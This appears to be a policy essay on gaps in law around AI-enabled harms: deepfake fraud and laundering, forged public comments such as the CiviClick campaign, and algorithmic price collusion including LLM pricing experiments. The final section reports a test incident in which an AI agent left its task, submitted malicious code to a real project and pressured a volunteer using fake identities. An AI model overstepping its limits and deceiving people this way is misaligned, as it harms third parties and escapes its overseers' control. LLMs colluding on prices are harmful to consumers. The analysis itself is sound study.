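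There is at least one report of AI agents being used to attack identity checks. FrankonFraud's *He Used AI Agents To Wear Other People's Faces And Steal Money*, a post on a fraud specialist's blog, describes a man who allegedly wrote agents to repeatedly get past Israeli banks' remote checks, and stole from hundreds of victims. A blog post about one suspect is weak evidence, but it fits the general trend. The trade publication AML Intelligence (2026) reported that a July 2026 FATF update found criminal use of AI in cryptocurrency fraud, hacking and laundering was growing "at scale".

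Automated laundering would still leave records, because every transfer passes through an account, but each bank sees only its own part. A scheme that puts three small payments through each of 200 accounts at 20 banks may look harmless to each bank. American law already lets banks share information about suspected laundering without being sued for it, and FinCEN strongly encourages them to do so, but sharing is voluntary.

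The remedies in FATF's scan are mostly stronger versions of existing controls. They include better live checks, more than one proof of identity, software that detects synthetic images, specialist police units and training for prosecutors. FATF's standards already require banks to assess the risks of new technologies, and the scan treats this as a foundation for dealing with AI. This supports the view that the existing legal framework can cover AI, but it doesn't show that banks and police can keep up. FATF warns that detection techniques can quickly become obsolete.

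One country in the scan is considering making the use of AI an aggravating factor in sentencing. That would probably do little to deter offenders who don't expect to be caught.

### Getting a transfer back

Victims usually care more about recovering their money than about a conviction. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program tries to recall stolen transfers that have gone abroad. A victim or bank reports the theft to law enforcement, which refers the case to FinCEN. FinCEN contacts its counterpart in the receiving country and asks it to have the payment stopped and returned. That country's authorities then act, if they can, under their own law.

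Between 2015 and April 2026, the program stopped $1.8 billion and recovered over $1 billion for 5,790 victims, according to FinCEN (2026). Of the $268.2 million it stopped from January 20, 2025 onward, it recovered $157.3 million, or about 59%. The program works best when victims report a transfer within 72 hours. The Arup employee discovered the fraud about a week after the last payment, outside that window, but the first accounts were in the same city, so freezing them would not have required foreign help.

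These savings average more than $170,000 for each person involved, but they are small next to the total losses. At an annual rate, the program has recently stopped about $215 million, roughly 1% of all reported internet crime losses in the FBI's 2025 figures. For business email compromise, the category closest to the Arup fraud, the share is about 3%. Part of the shortfall is outside FinCEN's control, because many victims pay in cryptocurrency, pay someone in their own country or report too late.

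Banks notice a good deal of suspicious activity. In September 2026 FinCEN announced that it had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American anti-money-laundering law, to identify nearly $13 billion linked to suspected digital-asset scams. But these reports mainly help investigators, and banks often file them after the money has left.

### Results before AI

The anti-money-laundering system had a poor record before deepfakes arrived. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that authorities in the EU confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014 and provisionally froze about twice as much. Europol's later estimates of the share recovered are also below 2%.

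In Becker's terms, a 1.1% confiscation rate works like a tax of about one cent on each dollar of criminal profit. Offenders also risk prison, but confiscation alone gives them little reason to stop.

Ronald Pol calculated in *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020) that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that complying with it costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. On this view, banks produce enormous amounts of paperwork and supervisors check that it exists, but the policy does little to hinder criminals.

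Both calculations depend on weak estimates of how much criminals earn. Drug dealers and fraudsters don't report their profits, so researchers extrapolate from seizures, surveys and assumptions about prices. Countries also record confiscations inconsistently. Still, only an enormous error would change the conclusion that authorities confiscate a small share of criminal profits. If Europol had overestimated those profits by a factor of five, the share confiscated would be 5.5%.

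The better reply to Pol is that comparing compliance costs with recovered funds is the wrong test, because it leaves out deterrence. If identity checks and monitoring make laundering slow, risky and expensive, some people never commit the fraud, and these prevented frauds don't appear in any statistics.

There is some evidence for this kind of friction. The scarcity of mules that Florêncio and Herley described kept the price of stolen bank logins to a small fraction of the money in the accounts. That burdened thieves far more than a 1.1% confiscation rate. Anti-money-laundering rules don't fully explain this, because banks could also reverse transfers. But thieves needed mules partly because an account normally had a real, identifiable person behind it.

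The deterrence reply is awkward for defenders of the normal-mechanisms argument, because a system that works mainly by making usable accounts scarce depends on identity checks, which deepfakes weaken. If Pol is right instead, the system was barely affecting criminals in the first place, so AI can do little to make it less effective. Neither position justifies presuming that enforcement is adequate.

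The officials who run the American anti-money-laundering system think it needs reform. Andrea Gacki, the director of FinCEN, told Congress that banks should not spend time and money reporting activity of "little to no value to law enforcement" (*Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki*, 2026). In April 2026 FinCEN proposed what Gacki called a fundamental reform, which would judge banks' programs by effectiveness instead of "mere technical compliance". The proposal isn't specific to AI, but if it moved staff from routine reports to suspicious accounts, it might help with AI-assisted laundering more than a rule written for deepfakes would.

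FinCEN can also act against a whole institution. In October 2025 it cut off the Huione Group, which it held responsible for laundering at least $4 billion, from the American financial system. But the business partly recovered within months, and by June 2026 FinCEN had to take further action against Huione's successors.

### Detection by the banks' own AI

Supporters of the existing system can plausibly argue that banks will have better AI too, since banks hold years of transaction records that criminals mostly lack. Public evidence for this is limited, but FATF's scan describes one success. A bank noticed that a company's payments were abnormal in volume, timing and amount, and asked for photographs of its premises. Image-analysis software found that the background closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer, so the bank treated the company as highly suspicious.

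The case shows how AI can improve detection by comparing an image with more past cases than any employee could remember. It provides no evidence of how often the software misses a fake or wrongly flags an honest customer. The first warning came from transaction monitoring, and FATF elsewhere stresses that human experts catch anomalies that automated systems miss.

The error rates matter because most customers are honest. Suppose a bank receives a million applications, 1,000 of them fake, and its software catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of honest applicants. Staff would have to review 10,890 alerts to find 900 fakes, so only about one alert in 12 would be right. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest applicants, there would be about 1,900 alerts, nearly half of them right, and reviewers could spend more time on each.

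If AI let criminals submit ten times as many fakes, the better software would still catch 90% of them, but the number getting through would rise from 100 to 1,000. To keep that number at 100, the bank would need to catch 99%, and the fakes are improving too. A bank could therefore truthfully report that its detection had improved while criminals opened more accounts than before.

Banks and their supervisors could check which of these is happening. They would need to test the software on known fakes, count the honest customers it rejects, and recheck a random sample of accepted accounts to estimate how many fakes it missed.

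## AI-written public comments and the rules on lobbying

American federal agencies that invite public comments on a proposed rule have no duty to verify commenters' identities, according to an article published by O'Reilly, and people who address a local board in California may use an alias. This makes it easy for the public to take part, but also easy to send comments in other people's names or to pass off a paid campaign as spontaneous opinion (astroturfing).

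### The Southern California air rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules meant to move homes from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules would have set sales targets for electric models and charged fees, starting at $50, on gas ones. The district estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths.

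Before the vote, the district had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, although most of its agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a syndicated Los Angeles Times report from February 2026. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He has not said who paid for the campaign, and nobody has shown that the gas company did.

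One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reported that several emails came from a single CiviClick address under different names. Neither fact proves forgery, since a real supporter might not read a template closely, and a platform might send many people's messages from one address.

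The district's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent the message and three knew nothing about it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, separately reached four people on the list, and all four said they hadn't written, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article.

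These checks give little indication of the share of false names. If everyone who didn't reply to the district had really written, the three denials would make up less than 2% of the sample, or about 350 false emails out of 20,000. If the five who replied were typical, 12,000 would be false. With only five answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. To estimate the share to within ten percentage points, the district would need about 100 answers, which would mean contacting more than 3,400 people at the same response rate. The result could still be misleading, because someone alarmed by a message they never sent may be more likely to reply.

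CiviClick denies sending emails without people's consent. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company contacted more than half a million people in the region. He also denies using AI in this campaign, although CiviClick offers clients AI tools that personalise messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* notes that the district never concluded that AI had written the comments. So the best-known American case of AI-generated comments may not have involved any AI-generated text. The more serious accusation, that people's names appeared without their consent, doesn't depend on whether AI wrote the emails.

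It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result, though with a 7–5 vote they needed to sway only one or two members. In a sponsored trade article that August, Klink said the platform had "made the ultimate difference". When the Los Angeles Times asked about it, he said the campaign was part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Both accounts may be skewed, since consultants have reason to exaggerate their influence in an advertisement and play it down during a scandal. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But the US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened a legal challenge if the board penalised gas appliances, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs.

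In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). In March, 22 state and local officials made a similar request and also wrote to three more district attorneys, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one since. An investigation could probably establish who agreed to send what faster than any survey, because CiviClick should have records. In the New Hampshire robocall case, subpoenas to phone companies identified the man behind the calls within weeks.

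Officials elsewhere have similar suspicions. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the emails. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake comments against renewable energy in several communities. Some agencies are considering systems to screen out AI-generated comments, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

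### Eighteen million fake comments in 2017

The largest known case of fake public comments was in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake.

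One college student had sent 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules, using software that made up names and addresses. The broadband industry paid for a campaign that submitted another 8.5 million comments, these ones opposing the rules. The campaign's contractors were supposed to recruit real people with offers such as gift cards, but instead they took names and addresses from elsewhere and fabricated consent.

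The FCC voted for repeal in December 2017. The attorney general's office published its findings in May 2021, when three of the contractors agreed to pay more than $4.4 million. Three more agreed to pay $615,000 in May 2023, almost five and a half years after the vote. The payments total about 59 cents for each fake comment in the industry's campaign. The office said the broadband companies had ignored warning signs, but it found no evidence that they knew about the fraud, so it did not accuse them of breaking the law. A client who hires a contractor and asks few questions may escape punishment even when investigators prove the fraud.

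Supporters of the normal-mechanisms argument can point out that New York used general laws against fraud and deception, without any statute on bots or AI, while critics can point to the delay. The case also shows that a large campaign needs little AI, since form-filling software was enough to produce millions of comments.

But AI could make such a campaign harder to detect. In November 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao found 1.3 million comments that used the same sentence structure with different synonyms. A language model can write each comment from scratch, with a different argument and different spelling mistakes, and leave no such pattern. Investigators would then have to rely on other evidence, such as when the comments arrived, where they came from, and whether the people named remember writing them.

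### Impersonated, invented and assisted commenters

Debates about AI-written comments often conflate three practices that the law treats differently. One is impersonating a real person. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a campaign using a platform called Speak4 sent emails about air-pollution rules, and at least ten of the people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle they hadn't written them. Since 2011, it has been a crime in California to impersonate a real person convincingly online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. That law may cover forged comments, but a prosecutor would have to prove one of those purposes, and a defendant could argue that an email about air-pollution rules defrauded nobody.

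When someone invents a commenter, as the student did in 2017, no real person finds their name in the record and complains, and an agency that writes to the sender may get a reply from the same software. Federal law forbids materially false statements to federal agencies, but it generally doesn't cover a comment to a regional air board. California's law on bots applies only when someone uses a bot deceptively to encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). Lobbying a regional regulator as an invented resident may therefore fall outside both laws.

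Using AI to help real people write comments is legal and often useful. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications for possible grounds of objection and drafts a letter for the user. A couple in Kent built it after spending, by their own estimate, hundreds of hours fighting a planning application. CiviClick says its AI asks people questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and then tailors an email to their answers. Without such tools, people with disabilities or little time may be unable to comment.

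AI-assisted comments can still mislead officials about how strongly people feel. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public engagement had always required some effort, and that AI could reduce that effort to zero. He asked, "How do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" More enforcement can't solve this, because nobody has committed an offence. Officials relied on effort as a sign of how much people cared, though the law never required anyone to provide that sign, just as Lessig's shopkeeper relied on being able to see that a customer was a child.

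### California's new ban

Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 in February 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, and the governor signed the bill on September 30. It should take effect in January 2027. The law forbids knowingly using AI to "falsely represent that a natural person" contacted a government agency, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). That seems to cover invented people as well as impersonated ones, so it fills part of the gap.

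But the ban applies only if the offender used AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have covered the campaign that inspired it, even if every name had been forged. It would not have covered the contractors of 2017 either. A ban on submitting comments under false names by any method would have covered these cases, and prosecutors would not have had to prove which software wrote an email. The legislature responded to a gap in general law with a rule that is too narrow because it covers only AI.

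The ban also has no penalty of its own. Prosecutors could probably use California's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation when a business breaks another law. The total for thousands of comments could be large. But prosecutors would still have to show that the defendant acted knowingly, and that requirement could protect a client who left the details to a contractor.

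Other parts of the law may achieve less. Under one, AI systems are not "persons" for the purposes of the state's laws on open meetings, public records and environmental review, but the Assembly committee observed that no agency currently treats them as persons. Agencies may also use detection tools that another California law requires AI companies to provide, but the committee describes those tools as recognising audio, images and video, so they may be useless for written comments.

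Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. One of them, the First Amendment Coalition, argued that bulk emails and excessive records requests have "analog equivalents and existing tools to address them". This is the normal-mechanisms argument applied to public comments. The group also feared that an agency could ignore an inconvenient request by declaring that an AI sent it. The legislature responded by protecting people who use AI for their own comments, as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". That condition is vague enough to worry a journalist who uses AI to send the same records request to 400 cities.

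### What lobbying disclosure covers

Disclosure laws exist partly to show who is paying to influence the government. Klink has not said who paid for the CiviClick campaign. The main federal law is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. It defines a lobbyist as someone whom a client pays to contact officials more than once, and who spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A lobbying firm has to register if it expects to earn more than $3,500 a quarter from a client, and an organisation with its own lobbyists has to register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Registrants file quarterly reports that list the client, the lobbyists, the issues, the houses of Congress and agencies they lobbied, and their income or spending, according to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026).

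A firm must register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act if a company pays it $4,000 to have a lobbyist phone two officials and the calls take up most of the lobbyist's work for that client. If the company instead pays the firm $500,000 to persuade 20,000 people to email a federal agency, the firm may not have to disclose anything, because it has not contacted an official itself. The act also exempts comments that an agency has publicly asked for. In 2007 the Senate voted 55–43 to drop a proposal to make paid grassroots campaigns report their spending. Federal lobbying revenue passed $5 billion in 2025, but that figure mostly leaves out such campaigns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026).

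Enforcement is also limited. Congress's record-keepers refer lobbyists who fail to file reports to the US attorney's office in Washington, DC. GAO found that they made 12,391 referrals for 2016 to 2025, of which about 46% had been resolved by December 2025, leaving roughly 6,700 open. The office has one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, and brings in prosecutors when needed. It told GAO that its resources were adequate. Many of the open cases concern people who no longer lobby for the firm in question, so the backlog may be less serious than it looks.

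Most registered lobbyists follow the rules. GAO estimated that 94% of quarterly reports had documents to support their income or spending figures, although 22% may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' previous government jobs. These figures cover only registered lobbyists. The law doesn't require GAO to look for people who should have registered but didn't, and a firm that runs comment campaigns may not need to register.

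State disclosures can reveal more, as in the Bay Area case. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the software company that sent at least 85 emails to the air district. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, used lobbying disclosures to show that the oil company gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Chevron did not comment, and the council did not answer questions about what the money was for. Takemura dates the emails to 2025, so the payment may not have funded them. The disclosures showed a possible interest, but not who had paid for which message.

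As introduced, SB 1159 would also have amended the Political Reform Act, California's law on lobbying and campaign finance, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026). The version the governor signed does not amend that act.

### Campaigns run from abroad

The rules are broader for foreign interests. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who try to influence American policy or public opinion for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register with the justice department. It has no spending threshold, and it covers public relations as well as meetings with officials. An American consultant who ran a comment campaign for a foreign government would normally have to register, although the same campaign for an American company might require no federal disclosure.

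The act depends on agents coming forward or prosecutors finding them, and it applies to work done inside the United States. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The Justice Department has used other laws against online campaigns. In July 2024 it disrupted a Kremlin-backed network of AI-generated personas that posed as Americans on X. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes the department's use of sanctions and money-laundering laws in such cases, and criticises the approach as reactive and case by case.

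A Russian operation that OpenAI described in October 2026 would be hard to deal with under a registration law. The operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge documents they presented as leaks, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Some of the claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them. An Iranian operation in the same report placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but its AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

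The American act would not cover a centre that worked only in Latin America, and staff who don't know they work for a foreign employer can't register as its agents. OpenAI banned the accounts, and it could act faster than a prosecutor because it could see how they were using its model. But the operators can switch to a model they run on their own computers.

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts more of the burden on platforms. It requires the largest ones to assess the risk of coordinated manipulation every year and to give approved researchers access to data. These duties apply before anyone has identified who is behind a campaign, so they are better suited to foreign campaigns than a register that relies on honest declarations.

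### Free speech and possible remedies

American constitutional law limits the possible remedies. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. But impersonation is easier to prohibit than anonymity. When the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the main opinion distinguished that law from laws against false statements to government officials. A ban on submitting comments in someone else's name would therefore probably survive a challenge.

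Requiring campaigns to disclose who paid for them also has some legal support. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Court upheld an earlier lobbying law that it read as covering an "artificially stimulated letter campaign". A narrow rule could require any company that submits comments in bulk to name its client and keep proof that each sender agreed. People writing their own letters would not have to disclose anything. The rule would have settled the main questions about the CiviClick campaign before the vote, and it would apply whether or not the company used AI.

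Agencies could also verify commenters. The Southern California district is considering a secure portal and a check that each sender is human. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring human verification of electronic comments to federal agencies, but it did not become law. A confirmation link sent by email would take an honest commenter a few seconds and would stop most impersonation if it reached the real person. It wouldn't stop someone who creates email accounts for invented people. Matching names to addresses would catch more of these invented commenters, but it would end anonymity, and the data could leak. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which wants the CiviClick campaign investigated, worries that stricter checks will discourage real people from commenting.

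Giving less weight to the number of comments would make fake ones less useful without requiring anyone to prove their identity. Federal agencies already have to respond to the significant points in comments, however many people make them. Schneier on Security's *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments* suggests that AI could pick out what is distinctive in each person's submission. This would work better against thousands of near-identical emails than against thousands of original ones written by a model. O'Reilly's article warns that "you cannot cluster your way to truth" when the comments are counterfeit.

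Elected officials, including several of the Los Angeles board members, will probably still want to know how many people support a rule, and it would be strange to ask them to ignore public opinion. They would learn more from a survey of a few hundred randomly chosen residents than from 20,000 emails, even if every email were genuine, because people who write to an air board are rarely typical of residents as a whole.

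## Pricing software, AI agents and offences that require intent

California's new ban on AI-generated comments under false names applies only to people who act knowingly. For most serious offences, prosecutors must likewise prove the defendant's state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. Intent means aiming at a result, and knowledge means being aware of the relevant facts. Someone is reckless if they see a risk and unreasonably take it, and negligent if they fail to take reasonable care, whether or not they noticed the risk. Negligence is the usual basis for civil claims over accidents, but it is rarely enough for a serious crime.

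In the scams and laundering schemes, somebody meant to steal and used AI to do it, so prosecutors had little difficulty proving intent. Intent is a bigger obstacle when software does something harmful that nobody asked for. Even with complete records, plenty of staff and a suspect within reach, investigators could then have no offence to charge, which would be a coverage gap.

The best-documented example comes from competition law, where price fixing also requires an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Two petrol stations that agree on a price commit a crime. If each station instead watches the other's sign and keeps its price up because it expects the other to match any cut, drivers may pay just as much, but there is no agreement and usually no offence. Economists call this tacit collusion, and courts have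 mostly tolerated it because they can hardly order a business to ignore its competitors' public prices.

### What RealPage's software did

RealPage is the largest American provider of software that recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two of its products worked. Both used confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Models predicted how likely prospective tenants were to apply for an apartment and existing tenants were to renew, and the software used these predictions to recommend a rent. Rules called guardrails could override the models, in ways that the government said tended to push rents above the competitive level.

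The department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case the following January. It treated each landlord's separate contract with RealPage as an illegal agreement. It alleged that landlords had agreed to share confidential information and to use software they knew would align their prices. As evidence that they knew this, it quoted a phrase RealPage and its customers used about a rising tide lifting all ships. It also alleged that landlords had discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings. In RealPage's favour, landlords did not have to follow the software's recommendations (Fortune, 2025).

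When competitors use the same company's pricing software, lawyers picture the arrangement as a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its contracts with the competitors as the spokes. The disputed part is the rim, an agreement among the competitors themselves. In the May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said these cases depend on whether there is a rim. If there is, courts can treat the arrangement as price fixing, which is automatically illegal and may be a crime. Otherwise, they weigh the harms and benefits of what may be an ordinary software contract.

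Courts have reached different results in cases about pricing software. In December 2024 a Seattle judge allowed a claim of automatically illegal price fixing to go ahead against Yardi, another company that makes rent-setting software. Judges dismissed two similar cases about hotel prices, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. Criminal law is even less certain. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, no court has tested how it applies to pricing algorithms. The Justice Department considered criminal charges over rents but chose to bring a civil case.

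### The settlement and its limits

RealPage settled with the department in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal the following May, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. RealPage paid the government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use competitors' confidential data, apart from narrow exceptions, such as one for buildings with little history of their own.
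- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- The existing models may not estimate price effects for any area smaller than a state.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- RealPage must stop surveying landlords for confidential data, accept a court-appointed monitor for three years and cooperate in the case against the remaining landlords.

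Renters received money through separate class actions. The first began in late 2022, and a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover rent paid from October 2018 onward, so some renters had waited eight years. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right.

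*RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, by the law firm Taft, told landlords they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". A critic quoted by Common Dreams called the RealPage settlement a sham and said that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". That overstates current law, which still requires proof of an agreement, but it may be right as economics, because sellers can keep prices high without seeing each other's confidential records.

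California and New York have both changed their laws. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The term covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, public or confidential. The law also forbids coercing someone into adopting a recommended price, and makes it easier for a lawsuit to survive an early request to dismiss it. But unless there was coercion, a plaintiff still has to prove an agreement.

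New York's law covers only rental housing, but it goes further. A landlord breaks it by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines several owners' data, even if the landlords had no separate agreement among themselves. RealPage challenged the law as a restriction on free speech, and a federal judge in Manhattan blocked part of it, finding the company "marginally" likely to succeed, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. New York has asked the judge to reconsider, which RealPage opposes, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The dispute casts doubt on the premise that legislatures can close gaps in the law as they appear, because New York acted within about a year of the federal lawsuit and then could not enforce all of its new law.

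### Collusion that nobody asked for

RealPage's landlords signed contracts and handed over data, so a court had human decisions to examine. Pricing software can also learn to keep prices high by itself. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello demonstrated this in 2020 with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that paid off. Two programs set prices for competing products, each using only its own history of results. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the programs settled on prices above the competitive level and learned to punish a rival's price cut before returning to the high price.

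Q-learning needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit it. Language models come already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two of them as competing sellers over 300 rounds. In each round, both models set a price, then received both prices and their own sales and profit. Each could leave notes for itself but could not communicate with the other. The instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars.

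The study's demand formula can be used to calculate what a seller gains by undercutting its rival. Each item costs a seller 1. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.92, each makes a profit of about 34 per round. A seller that cuts its price to about 1.66 takes customers from its rival and makes about 41 in that round. But if the rival responds and both end up at the competitive price of 1.47, each makes only about 22. One round at that price loses the seller about 12, more than the 7 it gained by undercutting. Software that takes enough future rounds into account may therefore keep its price high without any promise from its rival.

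The main experiment, run on GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024, tested two sets of instructions with 21 runs each. One repeated the importance of profit. The other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the instructions that stressed profit led to much higher ones and to combined profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit:

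| | Price | Profit per seller per round |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-5.2, average of the last 50 rounds | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.75 |

Buyers paid about 22% more than they would have in a competitive market.

Fish and colleagues also tested why this happened. They rewound the GPT-4 runs to an early round, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the price again. Across 3,024 trials, this raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by a similar amount. Concern about price wars therefore seems to be part of the cause, although replacing the notes also erased whatever else the models had written.

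*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found related behaviour in a market where sellers choose how much of several products to supply. The models divided the market between them, which would be a serious offence if human managers agreed to do it.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) studied the question in financial markets by simulating speculators with private information about an asset and letting Q-learning programs trade for them. A speculator who trades heavily on such information moves the price and leaves less profit for the others, so all of them do better if each trades cautiously. The programs learned to trade cautiously without communicating, and Fish and colleagues cite the work as showing that such programs can sustain profits above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues traced the cautious trading to two causes. In some markets the programs punished aggressive trading, much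 as the pricing programs punished price cuts. In others they stopped trading aggressively because it had gone badly for them before. The second cause is even harder to fit into the law, since it involves no threat that a prosecutor could compare to a conspiracy.

### How much the simulations show

Real markets have more sellers than these, along with new entrants, changing costs and managers who overrule the software. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they tested only one length of time. The results held when demand changed randomly and when products differed in quality. But one of their checks gives a reason to doubt that high prices would last. When the two sellers had different instructions, the one told about undercutting charged less and earned more. A firm that noticed this would have reason to change its instructions, which might push prices down.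 Both sellers in that check still charged more than the competitive price, however.

Evidence from real markets partly answers the objection. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that in Germany, profit margins rose when both petrol stations in a two-station area adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. We would expect this pattern if the programs were responding to each other, but it doesn't show whether the software learned the strategy or people chose the settings. Researchers have also found pricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion among sellers on Amazon. Together with the experiments, this evidence makes unprompted collusion plausible, but nobody has measured how much it costs consumers.

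Better evidence would not necessarily produce a case. Glad argues that automation helps investigators because every query to a pricing model leaves a log, and engineers, data scientists and salespeople may all become witnesses. This argument is strong for arrangements like RealPage's. But in the experiment with two language models, a complete log would show a legal instruction to maximise profit and a program that used public prices.

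Glad argues that intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it. This works well for one of Glad's examples, in which two competitors feed confidential data into the same model, each knowing that its data will shape the prices the other receives, but less well for two shopkeepers who each buy a chatbot and never think about the other's software. Glad may be right that "the model did it" is a poor excuse, but the shopkeepers need an excuse only if they have committed an offence.

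The law has always allowed tacit collusion, so supporters of the normal-mechanisms argument can correctly reply that AI has not created this gap. But the rule did less harm when tacit collusion was hard to sustain. If software makes it easy in markets where human managers would have undercut each other, the same rule will cost consumers more. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

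### The July 2026 test

Tacit collusion is legal for people too, but in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, an AI agent did something that would very probably have been a crime if a person had done it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had set several models a cybersecurity challenge. One agent went outside the test and submitted malicious code to a real software project, then used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

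AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took two. The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The incident shows that such behaviour is possible, but is little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

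The agent can't have committed an offence, because software is not a legal person. Even if it were, a prosecutor would struggle to prove the mental element, because AISI could not be sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

The people who set the agent's task were AISI's staff. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, impairing a computer through an unauthorised act is an offence only if the offender knows the act is unauthorised. Nobody at the institute told the agent to deceive anyone or knew that it was doing so. Recklessness would depend on whether the staff had seen the risk. AISI says it had considered open internet access acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough", which sounds more like carelessness than a crime.

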